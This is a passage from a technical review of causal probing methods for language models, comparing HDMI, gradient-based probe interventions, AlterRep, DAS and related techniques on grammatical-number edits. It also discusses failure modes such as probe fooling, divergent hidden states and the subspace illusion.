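The new method, Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI), takes its gradient from the language model's output instead of from a probe. For each sentence, the researcher supplies the word the model would normally give and the word it should give after the edit. For "the boy with the key", these are "locks" and "lock". HDMI changes the hidden state to widen the gap between the two words' logits:

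gap = logit(lock) − logit(locks)

Khorasani and colleagues made their edits in the last layer. There, a word's logit is the hidden state multiplied by that word's output weights, plus a constant, so the gradient of the gap is the difference between two sets of weights:

∇gap = w_lock − w_locks

Each step adds α times this difference to the hidden state, and the experiments used 30 steps with α = 1. Because this gradient is the same for every hidden state, the 30 steps together add 30 times the difference. In the last layer, HDMI is therefore a kind of steering, with a different vector for each pair of words. It isn't a GBI as defined here, because it has no probe, and it has no budget ε to limit the size of the edit.

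At an earlier layer, the gradient would have to pass back through the later layers, so it could differ from sentence to sentence. HDMI can also use several words at once, for example by raising "are" and "were" while lowering "is" and "was".

A theorem in the paper explains why HDMI lowers the original word's score as well as raising the new one's. Let d be w_lock − w_locks, and let ε limit the total length of the edit instead of the change in each coordinate. The gap between the two scores widens the most, by ε‖d‖, when the edit points along d. An edit aimed only at raising the score of "lock" points along w_lock and widens the gap by ε‖d‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between d and w_lock.

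Suppose w_lock is (1, 2) and w_locks is (2, 1), so d is (−1, 1). An edit of length 1 along d raises the logit of "lock" by 0.71 and lowers that of "locks" by 0.71, which widens the gap between them by 1.41. An edit of length 1 along w_lock raises "lock" by 2.24 but also raises "locks" by 1.79, so the gap widens by only 0.45. If the weights for "locks" were twice those for "lock", an edit along w_lock would narrow the gap.

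The experimental results are consistent with the theorem. When Khorasani and colleagues left the original word out of the objective, HDMI's reliability on Llama fell from 0.872 to 0.776. Completeness fell from 0.941 to 0.741, while selectivity stayed at 0.81. This is probably because "lock" and "locks" share most of their meaning. Subtracting one set of weights from the other cancels the shared part and leaves mainly the difference in number.

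### Scores on the Wikipedia sentences

The first test used the same collection of Wikipedia sentences as the earlier comparison:

| Method | Llama 3: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Pythia-70M: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.941 | 0.812 | 0.872 | 0.934 | 0.854 | 0.892 |
| AlterRep | 0.949 | 0.654 | 0.774 | 0.995 | 0.323 | 0.488 |
| PGD | 0.540 | 0.415 | 0.469 | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.609 |
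| FGSM | 0.581 | 0.334 | 0.424 | 0.439 | 0.996 | 0.610 |

The paper gives two reliability scores for PGD on Pythia-70M, 0.609 in the main text and 0.469 in the appendix. The lower score is probably a copying error, because all three scores in its row match PGD's scores on Llama to four decimal places.

HDMI led on both models, but the order of the other methods differed. AlterRep was far ahead of both GBIs on Llama but behind both on Pythia-70M. There, it changed the subject's number almost every time, but it also did a lot of damage to the neighbouring noun's number.

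FGSM failed differently on each model. On Pythia-70M, it hardly changed the neighbouring noun, but it changed the subject less than half as much as it should have. On Llama, it did badly on both counts. A weak edit alone would not explain the Llama result, because weak edits leave selectivity high.

FGSM may have scrambled both properties on Llama instead of changing one. Its completeness was 0.581 and its selectivity was 0.334, close to what an edit would score if it left both validation probes giving equal probabilities to every value. Such an edit would have a completeness of 0.5. Its selectivity would be about 0.33 if the probe had been confident beforehand, because the non-target property has three values here (singular, plural and no such noun).

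### Scores on other grammatical tasks

Khorasani and colleagues also used tasks from CausalGym, the benchmark of minimal pairs. The table gives reliability on Llama for seven of them, with the word that should come next after each arrow:

| Example | HDMI | AlterRep | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard that the customers hated → is | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.774 |
| The guard behind the managers → is | 0.967 | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.365 |
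| The farmer behind the actors embarrassed → himself | 0.901 | 0.788 | 0.693 | 0.405 |
| No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown → any | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| What the young man did was → make | 0.990 | 0.916 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| The fact that the brother said that the friend trusted → the | 0.914 | 0.911 | 1.000 | 0.907 |
| I know who the uncle grabbed food in front of → full stop | 0.635 | 0.684 | 0.958 | 0.950 |

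FGSM matched or beat HDMI on five of these seven tasks, so its poor result on the Wikipedia sentences is not typical of its results on Llama. But its scores varied widely. The last row is a filler-gap task, in which "who" belongs in the gap at the end, so no object should follow "of". On a very similar task that starts "I know what", FGSM's reliability was 0.095, compared with 0.773 for AlterRep, because its selectivity was only 0.050, even though its completeness was 0.976.

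Results on one model also did not reliably predict results on the other. On one task about subordinate clauses, FGSM scored 0.968 on Llama and 0.235 on Pythia-70M. Many completeness scores are exact hundredths, such as 0.98 and 0.73, which suggests that each task had only about 100 test sentences, so small differences between scores mean little.

The selectivity scores for these tasks are less informative than they seem. The non-target property is the most recent preposition among the last 12 tokens, sorted into five groups: "of", "in", "with" or "by", any other preposition, and none. The examples that Arora and colleagues give for several tasks contain no preposition. These tasks include the first and fourth rows of the table and a task on gender, in which the model should continue "John walked because" with "he". On these three tasks, all four methods had a selectivity of exactly 1.0 on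 both models.

The simplest explanation is that the property hardly varies. If every sentence has the label "none", the validation probe can predict "none" every time, and an edit is unlikely to change that prediction. Reliability then depends only on completeness, and an edit with completeness of only 0.5 still gets a reliability of 0.667. This doesn't explain every score, since HDMI's selectivity was only 0.841 on the task about the brother and the friend, whose example also has no preposition.

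A better non-target property for the first row would be the grammatical number of "customers", since a crude edit might change it along with the number of "guard". A perfect score on the current task shows that the edit changed the subject's number, but not that it left the number of "customers" unchanged.

### Why the GBIs did so much worse

In the earlier comparison, FGSM's reliability in the last layer was at least 0.92 on every model except BERT. Its reliability of 0.424 on Llama could be due to the model's size, its chat training, the probes or the choice of ε.

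Model size is the easiest explanation to doubt. FGSM scored 0.951 on Pythia-6.9B, which is nearly as large as this Llama model. It also scored 0.934 on Pythia-160M but only 0.610 on Pythia-70M. For size to explain these results, GBIs would have to fail at 70 million parameters, work from 160 million to 6.9 billion, and fail again at 8 billion.

Chat training can't be the whole explanation either, because Pythia-70M has had none. FGSM also achieved perfect completeness on the same Llama chat model in both tasks about the guard, which also concern subject number. So neither the model's size nor its chat training prevents FGSM from changing subject number. Either could still make the edit harder on Wikipedia sentences, which are much more varied than template sentences. Testing the version of Llama 3 without chat training would show how much that training matters.

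Weak interventional probes are a good explanation for some of the Pythia-70M results. On some tasks, these probes were only about 70 percent accurate, which made FGSM, PGD and AlterRep unstable, so Khorasani and colleagues used more of the interventional data to train the probes and less to check them.

Some scores still look suspect. On the task about "any", AlterRep, FGSM and PGD had completeness of almost exactly 0.5 on Pythia-70M, while HDMI had 1.0. Each pair of sentences appears in both directions, so an edit would score 0.5 if it always worked in one direction and never in the other. A badly placed probe boundary could cause such a one-way effect.

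On Llama, though, the probes were more than 90 percent accurate, so low accuracy can't explain the 0.424. The probes' gradients could still have pointed in an unhelpful direction, as happened with accurate probes in the Othello and Rayworld experiments.

Khorasani and colleagues list only three values for the budget ε (0.5, 1 and 10), while Canby and colleagues tried 29, of which 22 were below 0.5. Even the smallest of Khorasani and colleagues' three values allows an edit of length 32 in Llama's 4,096 dimensions. They don't give the typical length of Llama's hidden states, so it's unclear whether that is excessive.

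The scores look like those of an edit that was too large, at least on Llama, but this would explain the damage to the neighbouring noun better than the failure to change the subject. A large ε usually lowers selectivity, and FGSM's completeness of 0.976 and selectivity of 0.050 on the filler-gap task are what one would expect if ε were far too large. In the earlier tests on BERT, however, a large enough ε also brought completeness close to 1, whereas FGSM's completeness on the Wikipedia sentences was only 0.581.

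Davies and colleagues consider precise control over the balance between completeness and selectivity an advantage of GBIs over most other methods. Searching only three values, with a tenfold jump between the last two, gives up most of that advantage. HDMI was tuned even less, with one listed setting for α and the number of steps, but that setting happened to work well.

The published scores are therefore evidence against size or chat training as the sole cause, and they suggest that weak probes are partly to blame on Pythia-70M. They don't show whether the problem on Llama is the budget or the probe direction. Repeating FGSM with the same probe and many smaller budgets would distinguish the two. If reliability rose to around 0.9, the budget was the problem, but if it stayed low at every ε, the direction was probably wrong. Nobody seems to have published this test, so for now 0.424 is best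 read as FGSM's score under a coarse search, not as the most it can achieve on Llama 3.

### The circularity objection

HDMI's high scores don't show that the model normally uses the subject's number to choose a verb. The method picks the edit that most favours "lock" over "locks", so the output will change either way. In the last layer, the same formula works for any two words with different output weights. It could make the model prefer "dog" to "give" just as directly, although that choice has nothing to do with grammatical number. DAS has the same weakness, which is why Arora and colleagues tested it on arbitrary words. Khorasani and colleagues report no such control for HDMI.

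*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) shows that an optimised edit can be misleading evidence of where a model holds a concept. It studies truthfulness, which had seemed to be located in a particular set of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. A simple, unoptimised edit had very different effects on those heads than on randomly chosen ones. The researchers then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. Editing the chosen heads now worked much better than before, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well, so the optimised edit's success was no evidence that the chosen heads held the concept.

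Khorasani and colleagues judge HDMI only by validation probes rather than by the model's output. If the subject-number probe's prediction changes from "singular" to "plural", the edit has changed what the hidden state encodes, not just which word the model outputs.

This would be a strong answer in a middle layer, but it is weaker in the last layer. There, as in the BERT experiment, a validation probe may be detecting the coming verb instead of a separate representation of the subject's number. HDMI adds the difference between a plural and a singular verb to the hidden state, and such a probe would respond to that difference. HDMI's completeness of 0.941 may therefore partly measure the verb it was set to produce.

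Results on Pythia-70M give some reason to take this seriously. Arora and colleagues found that the model chose the right word only 77 percent of the time across CausalGym, where guessing would score 50 percent. Yet HDMI's completeness on that model was perfect or nearly perfect on almost every task. HDMI can evidently score high on completeness even when the model isn't good at the grammar being tested.

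HDMI also can't test properties that have no effect on the next word. No pair of verbs corresponds to changing the number of "keys" in "the boy with the keys", so a researcher can't use HDMI to find out whether the model ignores that number. The researcher can at least attempt the edit with a GBI, because its probe only needs "keys" to be labeled for number.

The paper's text-editing examples have a similar ambiguity. A variant called lookahead HDMI takes its gradient from words several steps ahead, so that earlier words can adapt to a later change. When the user asked for "were" in place of "was", the model changed an earlier "he" to "we". In another example, a boy "took his own bag", and the user asked for "her" in place of "his". The model wrote "her" and began the next sentence with "She", but left "the boy" unchanged. Khorasani and colleagues take "She" as a sign that the hidden state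 now encoded a different gender. But "her" was already in the text, and the model could have produced "She" from that word alone.

One useful control would be to build the edit from a different verb, adding the difference between "are" and "is" to a sentence that needs "locks" or "lock". If the model then prefers "lock", the edit has changed something more general than the score of one word. A second would be to apply HDMI in a middle layer with "dog" and "give" as the two words. The model's output should change, but the validation probe's prediction of subject number should not. If that prediction changes too, a high completeness score for "lock" and "locks" is not good evidence that HDMI found the model's representation of number.

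## When an intervention fools the probe or leaves the normal range of activations

HDMI's high completeness scores were hard to interpret because a validation probe can respond to an edit for the wrong reason. This problem is more acute for GBIs. A successful adversarial attack on an image classifier changes the label without visibly changing the picture. Similarly, a GBI might change the probe's answer without affecting whatever the model uses to choose a verb.

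### How an edit can fool a probe

A probe is trained only on hidden states that the model produces for real text. Many different rules can label those states correctly, so high accuracy doesn't show that the probe's rule matches the model's. The attack moves the hidden state in the direction that changes the probe's output fastest, which depends on the probe's rule rather than the model's. Where the two rules differ, the smallest change that flips the probe's label may have no effect on the model.

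Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The sign of the first determines whether the model produces a singular or plural verb. This coordinate averages +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but it varies a lot between sentences. The second is always close to +0.1 for plural subjects and −0.1 for singular ones, but no later layer uses it. A probe trained for accuracy will rely heavily on the second coordinate because it varies less, so suppose the probe's weights are (1, 20).

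A singular subject at (−1, −0.1) has a probe logit of −3. FGSM with ε = 0.2 moves it to (−0.8, 0.1), where the logit is 1.2 and the probability of "plural" is 0.77. The model still receives −0.8 from the first coordinate and produces a singular verb, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the subject's number. Raising ε to 1.2 would flip the verb, but it would also raise the second coordinate to 1.1, eleven times its normal size.

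Something like this happened to the image generator that Kos and colleagues attacked. It may also have happened to Tucker and colleagues' question-answering model, whose answers hardly changed even though the probe's parse did.

### Whether a validation probe settles the matter

A separately trained validation probe detects some of these failures. If the attack depends on a quirk of one probe's training, such as its random starting weights, it probably won't fool another probe, and completeness stays low. When Canby and colleagues tested GPT-2 and the three Pythia models, FGSM's completeness in the last layer was at least 0.85 on each, so quirks of a single probe can't explain most of its success there.

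Errors that both probes share are harder to catch. In the two-coordinate example, a second probe trained on new sentences would also rely on the by-product, and the same edit would fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 that an adversarial image made for one classifier often fools others, including classifiers with a different architecture or separate training data, and that these classifiers often assign it the same wrong label. Completeness measures how far an attack on one probe changes the output of another, so it is in effect a transfer rate. Either a real change to the representation or a mistake shared by both probes would therefore produce a high score.

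*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) gives a reason to take shared mistakes seriously. It compares two networks that compute the same function but have different internal representations. An attack on the input always transfers from one network to the other, but an attack on the first network's internal representation is very unlikely to work on the second. The paper studies separate networks rather than two probes on one model, but both probes take the same hidden state as input, so a GBI looks more like an input attack, which transfers.

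A literature search found no direct test of how often attacks transfer between probes in causal probing. The closest evidence comes from Canby and colleagues, who replaced their neural network validation probes with linear ones and found that the GBIs' scores on BERT hardly changed. This makes a weakness specific to neural networks unlikely, but linear and nonlinear probes could still have a weakness in common.

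Canby and colleagues did guard against one weakness the probes could share. They made the grammatical number of the two nouns independent in the validation probes' training data, but deliberately left it correlated in the interventional probes' data, as it would be in most real uses. An edit that fools the interventional probe through the neighbouring noun should therefore affect the validation probe less. Any other misleading pattern in the Wikipedia sentences remains in both sets.

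We should therefore also check a validation probe's result against the rest of the model, not just against other probes. Suppose every probe classifies the edited subject as plural, but the model still produces a singular verb. If substituting a hidden state from a real sentence about "boys" does change the verb, the edit has probably fooled the probes.

### Random edits of the same size

The model may also respond to the size of an edit, regardless of its direction, which is why Davies and colleagues rejected ε = 0.3. They don't report how much damage random edits of that size did. In BERT, changing every coordinate by 0.3 gives an edit of length 8.3, compared with 2.8 for the ε = 0.1 they chose.

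Random edits make a good control because their effects on any one property mostly cancel out. FGSM shifts a linear probe's logit by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An equally long edit with random signs typically shifts it by only ε times the length of the weight vector. If the 768 weights follow a bell curve, FGSM's shift is about 22 times as large. So if a random edit changes the model's answers, it probably didn't do so by changing the subject's number.

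Canby and colleagues report no random control. Their best ε for BERT's last layer, 0.112, is reassuringly far below 0.3, but they tested values up to 5.0. Running a random edit at each setting would show how much of the fall in selectivity came from the size of the edit alone.

An adversarial edit can pass this control easily, because the control tests only size. A stricter control would be to train a probe on shuffled labels and attack it with the same ε. This produces an edit of the same size by the same procedure, but one that targets no real property. If it changes the verbs as often as the real edit does, the real edit's direction had little to do with grammatical number.

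### Hidden states that no input produces

Even an edit that moves a hidden state in the right direction can produce a state the model would never compute from text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call an edited state divergent when it lies outside the range of real hidden states for the value the edit was meant to produce. For example, if an edit is meant to make the subject plural, the edited state is divergent if no sentence with a plural subject produces a similar one.

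Interchange interventions can also leave the normal range of activations, even though every number they use comes from a real input. Suppose the real states for one value fill a disc, with one state at the far right and another at the very top. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives a point 1.41 times the radius from the centre, which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes avoid this problem entirely.

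They also measured divergence in language models. They tested two methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding a difference-in-means vector and rebuilding hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, and ran Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model based on the original Llama. For each method, they calculated the earth mover's distance between the edited and real states, which is roughly the average distance the points in one cloud must move to turn it into the other. The edited states were further from the real ones than a comparison set of real states was, even though such edits often produce the intended behaviour.

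Grant and colleagues did not test GBIs, but there is little reason to expect GBIs to do better. FGSM builds its edit from the signs of a gradient and copies no values from a real hidden state. The budget ε keeps the edited state close to the original singular state, but the edited state may not be close to any real plural state.

### When divergence matters

Divergence is harmless if it does not affect later computation. When a layer multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W, adding any vector v for which Wv = 0 leaves the result unchanged. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of some coordinate, moving it from 2 to 7 does not change the output, even if 7 is far beyond its normal range.

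Grant and colleagues stress that whether a change is harmless depends on the claim a researcher is making. A change that cancels out before the final output can't mislead anyone about which answer the model gives, but it could still mislead a researcher studying the layers before it cancels.

Their example of harmful divergence is a small network with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network predicts class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. There are two real states for each class, and the edit adds the average difference between the classes to each class B state:

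| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B edited towards A, case 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B edited towards A, case 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed, but in case 1 the whole effect comes through unit 3, which is inactive for every real state. Someone counting successful edits would score case 1 as perfect evidence, although it doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

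Such an edit can also cause changes that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network so that it adds a value from the context and can also predict a class C. The edited state from case 1 gives A when the context value is below 0.75 and C above that, whereas none of the real states would give C until the value passed 1.25. If all the test contexts had low values, the edit would look safe. The equivalent in a language model would be an edit that gives the right verb in every test sentence but causes errors in a longer passage.

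### Ways to keep edits in range

One remedy is to move the edited state to the nearest weighted average of real states with the intended value. In the small network this removes the edit's effect, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that divergence caused the effect. But it removes the effect in case 2 as well, where the edit worked through a normal unit, because the point halfway between the two real class A states also has a total of zero. Grant and colleagues also suggest recording which units become active, which separates the two cases directly.

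They also tried training DAS to produce less divergence. Their counterfactual latent loss penalises the distance between the edited state and the average of real states that have the intended values. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). On simulated data with ten classes, training with a version of this loss instead of the usual one cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99 percent with either loss. Alignments with less divergence also tended to work better on classes outside their training data.

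Adding the same penalty to a GBI's loss would make hidden pathways less likely, but Grant and colleagues warn that it can't rule them out. They have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless. The average is also an imperfect target, because in their small network the average of the class A states is the halfway point that the network doesn't classify as A.

### The subspace illusion

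An edit can also work by combining a direction that has no effect with one that the model never normally uses, as the earlier swap along a diagonal did. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion and demonstrates it with a network that copies its input. For an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The first coordinate is disconnected, because it varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

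With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the third coordinate changes the output to 5, as it should. Swapping the part along the diagonal between the first two coordinates gives the hidden state (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. This happens because the disconnected first coordinate differs between the two inputs, and the diagonal swap carries that difference into the dormant second coordinate, which affects the output.

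Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the earlier one about Mary, John and the store. The model has to track whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to find one direction for this in the hidden state after layer 8 and another inside that layer's feed-forward block, which earlier work had found to matter little for the task. The table shows how much each swap reduced the right name's average score lead over the wrong name. A reduction above 100 percent means the wrong name scores higher on average.

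| What they swapped | Feed-forward block | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, swapping activations along one direction had a large effect, while swapping the whole block's activations slightly helped the right answer. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminated most of the direction's effect. The block's 3,072 activations feed into only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected and could contribute to illusory directions. Makelov and colleagues even found one after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

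The direction in the hidden state passed these tests. It was also similar to a gradient taken from the later attention heads that use the information, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, whereas random directions would give about 0.03. So a gradient can find a direction the model uses, at least when the gradient comes from the model's own components rather than a probe.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that information spreads across many directions in a network and that some of the variation will naturally fall in directions the next layer ignores, so a direction with a disconnected part can still correctly describe the network.

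They support this with the copying network. The third coordinate is obviously the right direction there, but it also has a disconnected part, and removing that part reduces the output after the swap from 5 to 1.8. The test would therefore reject the correct direction. The output is 1.8 only if the remaining part is left shorter than length 1. If it is rescaled to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' formula for a swap requires, the output is the full 5, but the remaining part of the illusory direction also gives 5 when rescaled. The test can't separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling.

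Wu and colleagues also object to the GPT-2 evidence. Intervening on the direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. They point out that the preference measure can show a change of about 50 percent when the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so one of them may matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own.

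The two groups' measurements agree. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got an IIA of 70 percent for the hidden state and 4 percent for the feed-forward block. Their reply shows that having a disconnected part isn't enough to discredit a direction. But it doesn't explain why swapping one direction had an effect when swapping the whole block did not, which is the more important result. Makelov and colleagues concede that two real signals inside the block could be cancelling out, but think this is unlikely to happen in every block where such directions appear.

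### Dormant directions and FGSM

GBIs usually edit the hidden state between layers, where Makelov and colleagues recommend intervening. They found no direction there that leaves every later component unaffected, so the illusion can't arise in quite the same way. Dormant directions are still a risk, especially for FGSM, which doesn't take the size of each weight into account.

In the copying network, x is −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one. The second coordinate is always zero, so a linear probe can't learn anything from it, and the probe's weight on that coordinate may keep part of its random starting value. Suppose two probes have weights of (2, 0.01, 2) and (2, −0.01, 2). They label real states identically. With ε = 1.2, FGSM moves a singular state to (0.2, 1.2, 0.2) using the first probe and to (0.2, −1.2, 0.2) using the second. Both probes now classify the subject as plural,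 but the network outputs 2.6 for the first state and −2.2 for the second.

Few coordinates in a real model are exactly constant, so the effect would normally be weaker. Training the interventional probe from several random starts would reveal the effect. So would comparing FGSM with an edit proportional to the probe's weights, because that edit would hardly move the dormant coordinate.

### What flexible maps imply for nonlinear probes

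A related problem is that a flexible enough transformation can match almost any network to any algorithm, as Sutter and colleagues proved. In their experiments, nonlinear maps reached more than 80 percent IIA on small networks with random weights. In the original DAS experiments, the first layer was the easiest to match to the algorithm, but this pattern disappeared with more powerful maps. Such maps could also align the smallest Pythia models with an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task, which those models can't perform. More encouragingly, the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as a model trained.

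The proof doesn't apply directly to GBIs. It concerns maps that a researcher can choose freely to make the model give the required answers, whereas a GBI's probe learns from labels and ε limits the edit. But a flexible probe can also compute something that the researcher then attributes to the model. The nonlinear Othello probes computed a disc's colour from whose disc it was and whose turn it was, and the edits succeeded because the model did use one of those two facts. Another probe might detect the word "boy" and label it singular. Its gradient could then make the hidden state less like "boy" without making it plural.

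This is a reason to start with the simplest probe that predicts the property accurately, and to report how the results change with larger probes. It also helps to repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the model, because if completeness is high there too, the score doesn't depend on anything the model has learned about grammar.

### Matching the check to the failure

| Failure | Sign | Check |
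|---|---|---|
| The edit exploits a quirk of one probe | The interventional probe's label flips and validation probes' labels don't | Probes with new random starts, new data and other architectures |
| The edit exploits an error that probes share | All the probes' labels flip and the verb doesn't | The hidden state from a real sentence with the intended value |
| The edit is too large | Unrelated predictions change | Random edits of equal size, and the same attack on a probe with shuffled labels |
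| The edited state activates a hidden pathway | Units respond that are silent for real inputs | Distance from real states, and tests in varied contexts |
| The edit uses a dormant direction | Swapping one direction works better than swapping everything | The swap without its disconnected part, and probes with new random starts |
| A flexible probe or map does the model's work | The method also succeeds on an untrained model | A simpler probe or a linear map |

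Real counterfactual sentences help with several of these checks. For "the boy with the key", a researcher can run the model on "the boys with the key" and see whether the edit changes the activations in roughly the same direction as the real change does. They can then find the real plural states nearest to the edited one, fit a flat surface through them, and measure how far the edited state lies from it. To learn what distance is normal, they can take the same measurement for real plural states left out of the fit.

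A large distance doesn't prove that an intervention failed. Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT to represent boards that can't occur in a game, and nearly all of its moves were legal for those boards. Grant and colleagues' definition of harmless divergence suggests following up by adding the off-surface part of the edited state to real plural states and checking whether the model's predictions change. If they don't, the divergence is probably harmless in the contexts tested.

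## When properties are correlated, stored twice or recovered later

Even a small, realistic edit can mislead a researcher. The probe that guides it may have learned two correlated properties, the model may hold another copy of the property, or later layers may restore the old value. Correlation tends to cause false positives, because the model's predictions may change in response to the other property. Extra copies and recovery tend to cause false negatives, because the edit has little effect even though the model uses the property.

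### A probe that learns two properties

A probe for the grammatical number of "boy" will also use the number of "keys" if that makes it more accurate. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove that a linear probe may do this even when it doesn't improve accuracy. The proof covers max-margin probes, which place their boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Ordinary logistic training approaches the same boundary if a linear probe can separate the classes perfectly and training lasts long enough.

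Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate for the subject's number and one for the neighbouring noun's, both positive for plural. The training data have plural subjects at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and singular subjects at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe with weights (1, 0) classifies all four correctly, and its boundary lies 1 away from the nearest examples. A probe with weights (1, 1) also classifies them all correctly, but its boundary lies 1.41 away, so training favours the second probe. The two nouns agree in half of these examples, so balancing the labels wouldn't have stopped the probe from using the neighbour's number. Training will give that number weight whenever it helps with the examples closest to the boundary.

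Edits based on the second probe change too much in some sentences and too little in others. To make the subject singular, FGSM with ε = 1.2 moves (1, 1) to (−0.2, −0.2), which makes both nouns singular. It moves (3, −1) to (1.8, −2.2), which the probe classifies as singular although the subject's own coordinate is still plural. AlterRep's reflection has the same two faults. INLP's projection moves (1, 1) to (0, 0), which erases the number of both nouns, and (3, −1) to (2, −2), where the subject is still plural.

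FGSM is the most exposed to a weak correlation, because it moves even a coordinate with a tiny weight by the full ε.

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that had no reason to use the property it removed. One was a RoBERTa model that judged whether one sentence contradicts another. The property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody", which often appear in contradictions. They trained the classifier only on examples with the same value for negation, froze it, and ran INLP to remove negation. Its accuracy should have stayed the same, but it fell to the level of random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in INLP's training data. Accuracy also fell below 60 percent in two similar tests on tweets, where the property was the author's gender or race. In amnesic probing, these drops would count as evidence that the classifiers used the property.

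Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. The researchers used a synthetic dataset where the task was to detect number words, and the label for this matched the label for sentence length in 80 percent of examples. They stopped INLP when accuracy began to fall. Changing a sentence's length then shifted the classifier's output by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP, because INLP had mixed the two properties together.

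Canby and colleagues reply that such criticisms rest on linear removal and on models that could retrain after the edit. The retraining objection doesn't apply to Kumar and colleagues' main INLP experiments, which kept the classifier frozen. Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, which trains the representation against a probe, and found that it often left the property in use. But they didn't test counterfactual edits, so their results don't apply directly to GBIs. Correlation can mislead a GBI but doesn't always do so, since in Canby and colleagues' own comparison, FGSM was highly selective in the last layer of every model except BERT, even though its probes were trained on correlated data.

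Deleting random directions is a poor check for correlation, because it will rarely affect the correlated property as much as INLP does, but it does expose damage from deleting too much. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT with visible words, INLP used 779 projections to remove grammatical relations. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1 to 8.7 percent, but the same number of random projections reduced it to 4.7 percent. LEACE used only 41 projections and lowered accuracy to 86.8 percent, while 41 random projections lowered it to 93.7 percent. Only the LEACE result is therefore evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

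A better sign of correlation is an edit that works when the two nouns agree in number and fails when they differ. The researcher can then retrain the interventional probe on balanced data, or only on sentences whose neighbouring noun is singular, and check whether the result changes. For removing a property, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, which erases linear information about the property while preserving the hidden state's covariance with the task label.

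### Spare copies in the same hidden state

A probe can be perfectly accurate while using only one of two copies of a property. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a hidden state that contains the same vector twice. If the probe gives the first copy zero weight, the gradient there is also zero, and a GBI changes only the second. A model that uses only the first copy will still make the same predictions, so the researcher will wrongly conclude that it ignores the property.

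They looked for such copies in BERT by splitting each fourth-layer hidden state into two halves of 384 numbers and estimating how much information each half contained about a word's depth in the syntax tree. The estimates were 2.2 nats for the first half, 2.6 for the second and 2.7 for the whole state (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the halves had held separate information, the whole state would have contained about 4.8 nats, so most of the information was in both halves.

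Their solution is the dropout probe. During training, a dropout layer sets a random share of the probe's inputs to zero, chosen anew for each batch. At a rate of 0.4, a probe that reads the property from one coordinate loses it 40 percent of the time, while a probe that reads copies from two coordinates loses both 16 percent of the time. Training therefore spreads the probe's weights across the copies. The researcher turns dropout off before computing the edit, and the gradient then changes all the copies.

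Adding dropout to the probes changed two of the negative results from the 2021 experiments on ambiguous sentences. Edits based on the depth probe, which had previously had no consistent effect on BERT, moved BERT's predictions in the intended direction. The question-answering model's answers, which had hardly changed before, also changed more. At that model's second layer, edits towards different parses shifted the answer probabilities by at most 2 percentage points with an ordinary probe, and by about 20 with a dropout rate of 0.5. The dropout probes were less accurate than ordinary ones, so better accuracy doesn't explain the difference.

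Tucker and colleagues also edited the question-answering model towards the correct parse of sentences like "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green". This improved its answers, which general damage to the hidden state would be unlikely to do. But the outputs of two models that judged whether one sentence follows from another never shifted by more than 1 percentage point on the ambiguous prompts, whatever the dropout rate. Both models predicted "entailment" for every prompt, so they may not use syntax, or their answers may be hard to change.

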